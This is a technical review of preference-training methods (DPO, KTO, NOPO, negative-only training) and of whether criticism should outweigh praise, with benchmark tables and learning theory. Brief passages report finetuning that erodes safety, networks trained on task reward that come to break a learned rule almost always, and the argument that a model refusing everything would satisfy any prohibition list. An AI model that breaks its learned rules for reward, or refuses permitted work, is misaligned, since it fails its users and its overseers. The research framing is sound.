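Later training can weaken what an earlier stage taught. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes results from the TRACE benchmark, which showed that training aligned models on a series of new tasks erodes their general ability, instruction following and safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) point out that finetuning often weakens safety even when the new data seem harmless. *SPO* (2024) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and then for harmlessness drastically reduced its helpfulness. The effect of later training varies, however. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested four pairs of goals and found that earlier preferences sometimes weakened, sometimes held steady and sometimes grew stronger.

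In one experiment, researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for helpfulness and harmlessness, one after the other, in both orders. After each stage, they measured the margin β(u⁺ − u⁻), relative to the original model, on held-out pairs for both goals. Training for harmlessness second reduced the helpfulness margin by 69 percent. Training for helpfulness second reduced the harmlessness margin by 24 percent.

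Harmlessness training lowers the helpfulness margin even in a model that never had helpfulness training, so these falls may not just be forgetting, although they look like it. The researchers tested both orders of training, so we can add the separate effects of the two stages and compare the sum with the change they observed.

| First goal, then second | First goal's margin after stage 1 | Effect of the second goal's training alone | Sum | Actual margin after stage 2 |
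|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF data) | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF data) | 0.93 | −0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Verbose, then coherent | 4.05 | −0.36 | 3.69 | 3.78 |
| Coherent, then verbose | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF data) | 14.07 | +1.32 | 15.39 | 16.93 |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF data) | 0.62 | +0.76 | 1.38 | 1.23 |

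The 69 percent fall is almost exactly what the sum predicts. The first lesson seems to have persisted while the second had the opposite effect. Only coherence lost more margin than its rival's separate effect can explain. These figures come from the probabilities of fixed answers, so they may not reflect what the models would write.

Later training can also leave earlier behaviour intact. Cho and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code maintained or improved safety on five sets of harmful prompts. In their model of training, a solution path with success rate g gains weight in proportion to w = exp(g/β). Average safety changes by Cov(s, w)/E[w], where s is the safety of a path and the covariance and mean are taken over the original model's paths. Safety therefore stays the same if safe and unsafe paths succeed equally often, and declines only if unsafe paths receive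 more reward. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists side effects of such training, including models that follow instructions less faithfully and abstain less often when unsure, but describes them as avoidable.

Small networks can lose a learned behavior almost completely. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), networks learned a rule of conduct and then trained in a setting that rewarded only task completion. Their probability of breaking the rule rose from below 0.7 percent to 99.9 percent. Networks that also kept training on all the earlier examples broke it at most 0.01 percent of the time. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) describes a network that retained 23 percent of a set of associations when extra practice came early and 99.5 percent when the same amount came late, but the size of the difference depended on a forgetting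 process built into the experiment.

Mixing older material into training is also an established precaution for language models. According to *Continual Learning in Transition*, InstructGPT's developers continued some pretraining during RLHF to limit the loss of earlier abilities.

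## Do training objectives based on loss aversion weigh criticism more?

Usually they don't. The best-known objective inspired by loss aversion, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), gives praise and criticism equal weights by default, and its developers recommend a balance that is even or favours praise. In their tests, most of the benefit came from making each answer gradually stop affecting training as the model moves far towards or away from it.

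### Loss aversion in people

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. It belongs to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome z by its distance from a reference point z₀, such as what they already have:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z ≥ z₀

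v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α if z < z₀

With an exponent α below 1, each further dollar matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity). The factor λ measures loss aversion. In experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) found median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. With those values, winning $100 adds 58 units of value and losing $100 subtracts 129. A person who weights outcomes by their actual probabilities would need a possible win of about $251 to accept a coin toss that could lose $100.

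Later research supports the average but shows that many people differ from it. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96, with a 95 percent interval from 1.82 to 2.10. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) ran two experiments with 1,524 people and classified about three quarters as loss-averse and one quarter as gain-seeking, meaning that they weighed gains more than losses. The loss-averse share may be lower outside the laboratory. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues) surveyed representative samples totalling 3,000 Americans and found that about half would accept gambles with a negative average payoff.

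Loss aversion also depends on the size of the stakes. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Zeif and Yechiam (2022) reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion for small amounts using the original procedure. They found none in five studies with 2,001 participants that presented gains and losses symmetrically. Someone who clicks a thumbs-down usually has no money at stake, so a factor of 2.25 from gambling experiments is a weak guide to how that person feels about a bad answer.

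The reference point can also move. Campos-Mercade and colleagues asked people how much tedious transcription they would do for pay, and varied their chance of receiving $20 instead of nothing, regardless of how much they worked. This changed what people expected to earn, and the willingness to work tended to change more among people who were more loss-averse. By analogy, the same answer might please a user who expected little and disappoint one who expected a lot.

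### How the KTO loss works

In KTO, the outcome is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, u = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Ethayarajh and colleagues call this quantity, which NPO and DPO also use, the implied reward. They assume that a person gains when a desirable answer becomes more likely and loses when an undesirable answer does.

The reference point is z₀ = KL(π ‖ π_ref), the average of u over the policy's own answers. An answer counts as a gain only if its log-probability has risen by more than this average. Sampling new answers would be slow, so KTO estimates the average by pairing each prompt in a small batch with an answer to a different prompt. It averages u over these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative result with zero.

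The power function in prospect theory made training numerically unstable, so the researchers replaced it with the logistic function σ. If s = σ(β(u − z₀)), the losses are:

- Desirable answer: λ_D · (1 − s)
- Undesirable answer: λ_U · s

The constants λ_D and λ_U are the weights on praise and criticism, and β controls how quickly the curve flattens. The derivative of s with respect to u is β · s(1 − s), and training treats z₀ as a constant. Gradient descent therefore moves the parameters in proportion to:

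- Desirable answer: +λ_D · β · s(1 − s) · ∇ log π(y)
- Undesirable answer: −λ_U · β · s(1 − s) · ∇ log π(y)

With equal weights, the two updates are exact opposites at any given value of u − z₀. The factor s(1 − s) is largest when u equals z₀ and approaches zero as u moves away from z₀ in either direction. The table gives the size of the update relative to its size at zero, with β = 0.1. NPO has no reference point, so its column uses u alone.

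| u − z₀ | KTO, praise or criticism | NPO, criticism |
|---|---|---|
| +50 | 0.03 | 1.99 |
| +20 | 0.42 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −20 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| −50 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Both methods limit criticism of an answer once it has become much less likely. KTO also reduces criticism of a bad answer that has become much *more* likely, and praise for a good answer that has become much less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, since an answer labelled good may be mislabelled if it keeps becoming less likely during training. It may equally be a hard example that the model needs to learn. They suggest a lower β and more passes through the data if the model learns too little.

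As with NPO, how much the update shrinks depends on how far the answer's probability has changed since training began, so an answer that was already very unlikely before training can still receive a full-sized update.

The reference point slightly favours praise, because z₀ can't be negative. Suppose a praised answer has reached u = +10 and a criticised one u = −10. If z₀ is 0, both updates have 79 percent of their maximum size. If z₀ is 10, the praised answer's update rises to 100 percent and the criticised one's falls to 42 percent. Even with equal weights, updates from criticism therefore shrink sooner than updates from praise, as long as training has moved both answers in the intended directions.

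### The recommended weights

Both λ_D and λ_U are 1 by default. For datasets with n_D desirable and n_U undesirable answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

so the total weight on praise should equal the total weight on criticism or exceed it by up to half. With ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, each desirable answer should count 10 to 15 times as much as an undesirable one. They suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxicity they suggest giving criticism the larger total, but they report no experiment on this.

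The name Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) has misled some readers about how the method weighs criticism. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that under KTO a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but it gives both a default weight of 1.0.

To test different weights, the researchers trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, holding λ_U at 1 and varying λ_D. The benchmarks were GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and HumanEval (programming).

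| λ_D | Heavier signal | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Criticism, 2 : 1 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | Criticism, 4 : 3 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1 | Neither | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | Praise, 4 : 3 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2 | Praise, 2 : 1 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

The first row comes closest to human loss aversion, and its BBH score is the worst by a wide margin. Supervised finetuning alone scored 46.3. On GSM8K, however, doubling the weight on praise lowered the score more than halving it did. HumanEval scores barely changed.

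These results support equal weights more than favouring praise. A 4:3 ratio in favour of praise is within the recommended range, but it lowered the BBH score by 7 points. When Ethayarajh and colleagues unbalanced the data in four datasets, that ratio worked best for three of them, and 1:1 worked best for UltraFeedback.

The advice also differs from the results of the experiments with fresh mathematics answers, where weighing criticism two to ten times as heavily as praise did well. KTO normally trains on a fixed set of answers, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and losses also differ.

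### What loss aversion would do when raters disagree

The weights have a simple meaning when several people rate the same answer. If a share p of them approve, the average push on the answer is proportional to

λ_D · p − λ_U · (1 − p)

because the factor s(1 − s) is the same for praise and criticism of one answer. KTO pushes the answer up only if p is greater than λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U).

| λ_U : λ_D | Approval needed |
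|---|---|
| 1 : 1.33 | 43% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 2.25 : 1 | 69% |
| 9 : 1 | 90% |

With Tversky and Kahneman's loss aversion factor, training would make a model less likely to give an answer that 60 percent of raters liked. This would make little sense for poems, but it could for toxic language, where a developer may want to avoid anything that even a minority finds offensive.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when raters disagree about which of two answers is better, KTO with equal weights raises the probability of the majority's favourite relative to the alternative. DPO can give the minority's favourite a higher probability if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. They warn that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

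### Which part of the psychology does the work

KTO outperformed DPO in many of the original tests. With the same model and data, it scored 53.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 40.0 for DPO and 39.0 for supervised finetuning. It scored lower than DPO, 31.2 to 36.5, on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages. In a separate test with Mistral-7B, human judges preferred the KTO model's answers to reference answers 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for the DPO model's answers.

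KTO also worked when praise was scarce. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 percent of the desirable answers used to train Llama-7B and raised λ_D to 13.33, and the model still outperformed its DPO counterpart. This shows that KTO doesn't need matched pairs. But the adjustment required the opposite of loss aversion, since each praised answer counted about 13 times as much as each criticised one.

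To find out which features mattered, the researchers changed them one at a time:

| Version | GSM8K | BBH | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 39.9 |
| Reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 38.1 |
| Curve replaced by log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.4 |
| Curve replaced by a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 29.7 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

The objective's curve matters most, because updates never fade with a straight line, as in gradient ascent. The reference point helps less. Removing it lowered the score only from 12.5 to 12.1 on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests.

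Of the variants tested, the log σ version is the closest to a loss-averse curve. If distance from the reference point is measured as β(u − z₀), a move of 2 in the bad direction lowers the value by 1.43, while the same move in the good direction raises it by 0.57. That ratio of 2.5 is close to the human one. DPO has the same curve, so its implied value function is loss-averse in this sense, while KTO's standard curve changes by 0.38 in either direction. Yet replacing KTO's curve with log σ removed nearly all of its advantage over DPO.

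The experiment can't show whether loss aversion caused the damage, because the log σ curve also keeps producing large updates for answers that training has failed to move in the right direction. If many of those answers are mislabelled, the model learns from the errors.

Changing λ_D and λ_U is not a clean test of loss aversion either. In prospect theory, λ applies to outcomes below the reference point, whereas KTO weights each answer by its label, whether the answer is currently above or below that point. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this difference and leave separate weights for gains and losses to future work.

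Even the useful curve in KTO is only loosely based on measurements of people. Diminishing sensitivity inspired it, but KTO's version is far stronger than the human one. Under the 1992 estimates, the value of one more dollar falls by only 42 percent between a gain of $1 and a gain of $100. In KTO with β = 0.1, the effect of one more unit of log-probability falls by 99.98 percent between a gain of 1 unit and a gain of 100. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" acknowledges that the value function for monetary gambles is almost certainly different from how people judge text.

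*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* places KTO, DPO and PPO in a family called human-aware losses, which apply a value function to an answer's implied reward relative to a reference point. The value function must never decrease, but it doesn't have to be steeper for losses than for gains. In tests on seven models, DPO and a simplified version of PPO matched or beat two methods outside the family, although the gap was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. The simplified PPO used rewards of +1 and −1, and it matched DPO on every model except the largest.

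### Methods that followed KTO

Later versions of KTO mostly changed what receives a label. Standard KTO, like GRPO, penalises every token of a wrong solution. In *Step-KTO*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) added a separate KTO loss for each step of a mathematical solution, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to judge whether the step was correct. They describe the value function as emphasising human-like loss aversion, but trained on balanced numbers of good and bad solutions.

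After three rounds of training with Step-KTO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 63.2 percent of MATH-500, a 500-problem test, up from 53.4 percent. Ordinary KTO reached 60.6 percent, and finetuning only on correct solutions reached 53.8 percent. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a flawed step fell from 27.3 percent to 19.9 percent with Step-KTO and to 21.1 percent with ordinary KTO. Most of the improvement on both measures therefore came from KTO itself, and judging each step added a smaller gain.

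In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to programs. They tested each function in a program separately, so the step-level loss penalised only the functions that failed. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, this improved on ordinary KTO by 11.5 percent on BigCodeBench Hard and 7.7 percent on LiveCodeBench. These are relative gains from a low base. The original model solved only 5.4 percent of BigCodeBench Hard, so the gain there is less than one percentage point.

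Models did worse when trained on labels from an AI judge instead of unit tests. The judge labelled too many functions as failures. Step-KTO also relies on an AI judge for its step labels, so it may have a similar weakness.

One method, *MDP-GRPO* (2026), does try to weigh criticism more. It trains models to follow several instructions at once, and it passes GRPO's advantages through a bounded, asymmetric curve before the update. The stated reason is that treating good and bad answers equally doesn't penalise a model enough when it breaks a strict requirement. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought heavier criticism might help with this kind of task.

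Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, used a different part of prospect theory, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of typical ones. In one of their examples, a gamble has a 60 percent chance of paying $50 and a 20 percent chance of paying $100, but a person might treat these chances as 50 and 30 percent. The original KTO paper left out this distortion because people never see a model's full range of possible answers.

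Humanline makes two changes to an existing loss such as DPO, KTO or GRPO, and neither gives criticism more weight. It regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, and it limits how much the ratio between their probabilities for any token can affect training. In the instruction-following tests, that ratio could range from 0.22 to 4.48, so it could rise or fall from 1 by about the same factor.

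Without these changes, training Llama3-8B-Instruct on fresh answers produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed dataset. Humanline closed that gap using the fixed dataset, provided that the original model gave the answers a reasonably high probability. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and the rest came from limiting the ratios.

Liu and colleagues proved that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of sampling according to people's distorted perception of probability. This may explain why clipping works, but the usual explanation, that clipping keeps training stable, could also be right. Humanline also helped with mathematics, where a program checks the answers. With it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched ordinary GRPO's accuracy of 59.3 percent while collecting new answers 64 times less often. The researchers suggest that human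 perception may still matter because the reasoning is in words, but greater stability seems a simpler explanation.

### A loss-averse rater and a loss-averse model

KTO's value function is meant to describe the person who benefits from the answers. If that person is loss-averse, the labels may already reflect it. Suppose an answer has merits worth 3 points and flaws worth 2, and a rater counts flaws double. The answer then feels like a loss of 1, and the rater gives it a thumbs-down. A developer who also doubles the weight on thumbs-downs counts the same loss aversion twice. Equal weights may be enough to satisfy this rater, but the developer would have to give the rater's criticism less weight than praise to recover the unweighted balance of merits and flaws.

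Training a model with a loss-averse objective doesn't necessarily make the model itself loss-averse. The KTO weights control how strongly a label changes an answer's probability, not how the model makes risky choices later. A model trained with heavily weighted criticism could avoid answers that some people dislike and still accept every favourable bet.

In tests, current models showed little loss aversion in their choices. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble, with stakes of up to £12. Estimated loss-aversion factors ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, all below the human average. When the models rated how a single outcome would feel, eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses overall. Gemini-3-flash gave large wins the highest possible rating but placed large losses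 only about halfway down the negative side of the scale.

The result depended on how the researchers asked the question. When two of the models rated many outcomes together, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts, and the preference for gains mostly disappeared. The models' ratings also didn't reliably explain their choices better than the amounts of money did, so a model's stated feelings about losses shouldn't be treated as evidence of how it will act.

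These patterns may come from text instead of feedback. Marks and Vollberg found the stronger response to gains in a version of Llama-3.1-405B that had only been pretrained, though they call this result preliminary. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) proposes that human language contains people's habits of judging risk, and that models learn those habits along with the language. Neither paper compares a model before and after KTO, so they can't establish whether KTO changes a model's attitude to risk.

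## Does a criticism carry more information than praise?

A criticism carries more information than praise when most answers are good, and less when most are bad. It can also be more trustworthy, because some checks can prove that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Even then, the model has to learn what to do instead, which it can do from good examples, earlier training, or a criticism that includes the fix.

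### Counting the possible answers

Whether a criticism carries more information than praise depends on how many of the possible answers are right. If only one of 100 answers is right, praise identifies it, while criticism of one answer leaves 99 candidates. If 99 are right and one is wrong, criticism identifies the wrong answer, and praise for one answer gives almost no information about the others.

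In information theory, a verdict with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. If m of the 100 answers are right, and every set of m answers is equally likely to be the right one, "yes" has probability m/100.

| Right answers out of 100 | Bits from "yes" | Bits from "no" | Average bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
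| 90 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

The rarer verdict carries more information, so criticism becomes more informative than praise as a model improves. The amount also depends on the probability the model already assigns to the answer being judged. If the model gives one answer a 90 percent chance of being right, a "no" to that answer carries 3.3 bits, even if 99 of 100 possible answers are wrong.

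A task may not need all of this information. When 99 out of 100 answers are right, a "yes" carries only about 0.01 bits, but it still gives the model an answer it can use. Praise can be enough when the model needs only one good answer, but to avoid every bad answer, the model has to learn which ones are bad.

### Checks that can refute but not certify

These calculations assume that every verdict is true. Programming problems often come with a few public tests. A program that fails one is wrong, but a program that passes them all may still fail on other inputs. Xu and colleagues call this one-sided verifiability and measured it on answers from Qwen3-4B. For logic puzzles, they checked the format and the permitted values but not the clues. For mathematics, the model reviewed its own solutions for errors.

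| Problems | Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and values | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | Model's own review | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

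The larger Qwen3-8B gave similar results, and across both models 20 to 67 percent of the accepted programs were wrong. The 100 percent figures are true by definition, because a program that fails a public test also fails the full set of tests.

Unreliable praise can still be informative. The figures for CodeContests imply that about 25 percent of the model's programs were correct, compared with 79 percent of those that passed the public tests. On OlympiadBench, praise was less informative than criticism. About 50 percent of all answers were correct, compared with 54 percent of those that passed the review and 4 percent of those that failed it.

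Xu and colleagues' method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), never reinforces an accepted answer. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers, and the check accepts or rejects each one.
2. Each rejected answer receives the fading penalty from NPO.
3. NOPO multiplies that penalty by the share of the 16 answers that the check accepted.

If the check rejects all 16 answers, the multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This avoids penalising answers to problems where the model has no plausible alternative. If the check rejects a share p of the answers, the total penalty is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when half are rejected.

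The multiplier is also the size of the advantage that GRPO gives a wrong answer before dividing by the standard deviation. NOPO therefore resembles GRPO with the praise removed and a fading penalty added. The number of accepted answers still affects training through the multiplier. Without the multiplier, NOPO's average lead over GRPO on Qwen3-8B fell from 3.9 points to 1.1.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The first column of scores averages all five sets of problems.

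| Training | Average pass@16 | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 25.0 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 50.7 | 22.4 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 52.9 | 26.9 | 67.0 |

NOPO did best when the model had many attempts, and it did about as well as GRPO at four attempts. GRPO was far better for a user who wants a single answer, even though about a fifth of its praise was initially false. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO reached a pass@1 of 29.4 percent, while NOPO's 25.3 percent was slightly below the untrained model's 26.0 percent.

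Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems in these experiments, although the model never saw the results of the hidden tests. The gains also appeared on new problems. After training on CodeContests, NOPO averaged 29.5 percent at pass@16 on three other programming sets, compared with 23.3 for GRPO and 23.7 for the untrained model. Long training dominated by penalties could make entropy run out of control, so the researchers kept the last version saved before that happened.

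It is less clear that false praise explains NOPO's lead. GRPO increased the share of accepted CodeContests programs that were wrong, while NOPO lowered it from 20.7 to 16.6 percent. But on Qwen3-4B, NOPO's lead over GRPO was smaller on TACO (3.6 points) than on CodeContests (6.7 points), even though false praise was three times as common on TACO. Zhu and colleagues found that criticism also preserves variety when the check is accurate, which probably accounts for part of the lead.

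Reliable criticism also has to be common enough to learn from. On OlympiadBench, where the check caught at most 13 percent of errors, NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 0.5 points lower with the larger one.

### The argument for prohibitions

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that researchers should train models mainly on what people reject. The paper offers a theory and no new experiments. It makes three main claims:

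- **Preferences depend on one another.** The best level of detail depends on the reader's expertise, which also affects what counts as helpful or concise. No finite set of rules or examples can specify all of this.
- **Errors are separate.** A false statement is false whatever the answer's tone or length, so people can check each prohibition by itself.
- **Prohibitions converge.** Each new one removes some answers and never restores any. After enough of them, almost any remaining answer is acceptable. Preferences can conflict, since people may prefer one answer in one context and its rival in another.

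Cheng bases the argument partly on the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a universal claim, while no number of confirming cases proves it. For example, one failed test refutes the claim that a program works on every input. The asymmetry is reversed for the claim that a statement has a proof. Praise is then the more reliable signal, because one valid proof establishes the claim and any number of failed attempts leaves it open.

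Prohibitions may not converge on good answers, because the good ones can still be a small minority of the answers left. The question "What is 17 × 24?" has one right answer and infinitely many wrong ones, so forbidding wrong numbers one at a time never isolates 408. A general rule against false arithmetic would isolate it, but only for someone who can work out the answer.

Behaviour that avoids everything forbidden may be harmless but useless. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the extreme example of a model that outputs only "I am a language model" and so never states a falsehood. A model that refused every request would likewise satisfy any list of forbidden content. A developer could also forbid unhelpful refusals, but deciding which refusals are unhelpful takes the kind of judgement in context that Cheng wants to avoid.

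Some of Cheng's own examples depend on context. A rule against revealing private data shouldn't stop a patient from seeing their own test results, and a rule against contradicting established facts would exclude much fiction. Prohibitions can conflict only if one of them forbids an omission, because otherwise a refusal satisfies them all. For example, a ban on medical advice may clash with a ban on leaving someone in danger without a warning. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, consider conflicts inevitable in any set of written principles for a model.

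The experiments that Cheng cites show that criticism can work well, but not that it works for Cheng's reasons. In most of them, the model also had another source of guidance. The model in Zhu and colleagues' experiments already had good alternatives, D²O used the model's own answers, and the best results with NPO also used text that the model was meant to retain. In mathematics, wrong answers also vastly outnumber right ones. Cheng describes KTO as weighting losses more heavily, but it doesn't do so by default.

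Cheng also cites Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles, and describes those principles as mainly negative. But the model uses the principles to revise its answers and to choose between pairs of answers. It then learns from these revisions and choices, which include praise.

Cheng predicts that more capable models will write shorter, denser answers because they have learned more about what to leave out. So far only informal observation supports this, and in Tang and colleagues' experiments, criticism alone made answers longer.

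The paper accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions. It proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and preferences for the rest. This narrower proposal avoids the problem of a model that refuses everything, but developers would still have to decide what to do when prohibitions and preferences conflict.

### Positively and negatively worded principles

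If prohibitions capture human judgement better, they should predict people's choices better. Kyrychenko and colleagues tested 185 principles on 1,800 conversations, each with two possible answers and a record of which one a person preferred. For each principle, Llama-3-8B picked the answer that fitted it better, and the researchers checked whether the person had picked the same one.

Positively worded principles, such as choosing the most reliable answer, matched human choices more often than negatively worded ones, such as choosing the least aggressive answer. The odds of a match were 1.27 times as high. For example, if negative principles matched 55 percent of choices, positive ones would match about 61 percent. Both kinds predicted people's choices only modestly, with an average match of 57.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

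Trained models showed roughly the opposite pattern. The researchers trained a version of Llama-3-8B on conversations about harmful requests, using 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution. For each principle, a separate model then judged whether the trained model's answers followed it better than the original model's. The trained model won 63 percent of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62 percent on caution with medical advice. It won only 26 percent on friendliness and 25 percent on putting humanity first.

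Wording is probably not the only cause. The principles that the model followed well were mostly specific and about safety, like its training data, while many that it followed badly were broad. The worst result, 23 percent, was for a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity. Averaged over all 58 principles, the trained model won only 45.5 percent of comparisons, so training had not made it follow the constitution better overall.

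Both results are compatible with Cheng's narrower proposal. A specific prohibition may be easier for a model to follow, while a positive principle gives more information about which answer people want.

### What good examples can teach by themselves

In 1967, E. Mark Gold introduced a framework in learning theory that makes the question precise. In it, a learner has a list of possible rules and sees examples one at a time. After each example, it guesses the rule. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right rule, whatever the order of the examples.

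Suppose the rule permits either every whole number or every whole number except one. The learner sees only permitted numbers, and each of them appears sooner or later. If 4 hasn't appeared after a thousand examples, it may be forbidden, or it may not have come up yet. If the learner guesses "every number" after any finite set of examples, those examples also fit a rule that forbids some number the learner hasn't seen, so no strategy can succeed for every possible rule.

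The problem is easy when the learner sees labelled examples of both allowed and forbidden numbers. It guesses that every number is allowed until it sees a forbidden one, which identifies the rule. This resembles the case where 99 of 100 answers are right and the rare "no" carries nearly all the information.

*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the general results. With labelled examples, a learner can succeed on any list of rules that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that a learner given only good examples can succeed only if each rule has a finite set of examples that no stricter rule on the list also permits. The rule "every number" has no such set.

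Producing good answers is easier than identifying the rule. In the example, a learner that always names a number larger than any it has seen makes no more mistakes once it has seen a number larger than the forbidden one. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every countable list of rules, a learner can produce new permitted answers from good examples alone, as long as each rule permits infinitely many answers.

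This strategy avoids errors by leaving out all the smaller numbers that haven't appeared, although at most one of them is forbidden. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most lists of rules, a large class of models, including those that predict one token at a time, can't learn from good examples alone both to avoid errors and to cover everything permitted. Adding negative examples makes both possible for every countable list. The result resembles the experiments in which praise alone reduced variety, but it applies to unlimited data, so it can't explain those experiments by itself.

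Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied the same framework to hallucinations. Their detector can check whether a model can produce a given statement, and must decide whether the model ever produces a false one. If the detector learns only from true statements, this is exactly as hard as identifying the rule, and therefore impossible for most lists.

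A detector given statements labelled true and false can always detect hallucination eventually, and it uses only the false ones. It reports hallucination if the model can produce any statement labelled false, and reports none otherwise. Any falsehood the model can produce will eventually appear with a label, so the detector's verdict eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

Karbasi and colleagues see this result as theoretical support for human feedback. The support is limited because the proof assumes that people eventually label every false statement and never make a mistake. The paper leaves open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it would still work if some labels were incorrect.

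Some useful kinds of rule can be learned from good examples alone. *Proper Learning of k-term DNF Formulas from Satisfying Assignments* describes a result by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for rules that require several simple conditions, such as "polite, in English and under 100 words". A learner can start with every condition it can think of and cross out any that a good example fails. It may keep a few unnecessary conditions, but it won't accept an answer that breaks the real rule.

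A list of prohibitions, such as "not rude, not false and not private", has the same form. If prohibitions were as few, separate and easy to check as Cheng suggests, a model could learn them from approved answers alone.

Sometimes a learner can work out which examples are good without being told. Li and colleagues studied pairs of one permitted and one forbidden item, with no label showing which is which. If exactly one number is forbidden, it appears in every pair, so the learner can look for the number the pairs share. This works even if a finite number of the pairs are false. By contrast, a single false example can make any learner fail if it sees only supposedly good examples, because those may include the forbidden number.

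Other rules cannot be learned without the labels. If the permitted items are either all the As or all the Bs, pairs of one A and one B fit both rules equally well, but one labelled example would show which rule is correct.

### Criticism in words

A written comment can carry much more information than a bare "no". Suppose the right answer is a whole number from 1 to 100 and a model guesses 50. "No" leaves 99 possibilities, "too high" leaves 49, and "it should be 37" leaves one. The last comment is both a criticism of the guess and an example of a better answer.

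An early training method used comments to produce such examples. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) collected 100 human comments on summaries of Reddit posts. A model used each comment to write 20 revisions of the summary, and a program picked the revision most similar in meaning to the comment. The researchers then finetuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions, so the final model learned from the criticism through positive examples of corrected summaries.

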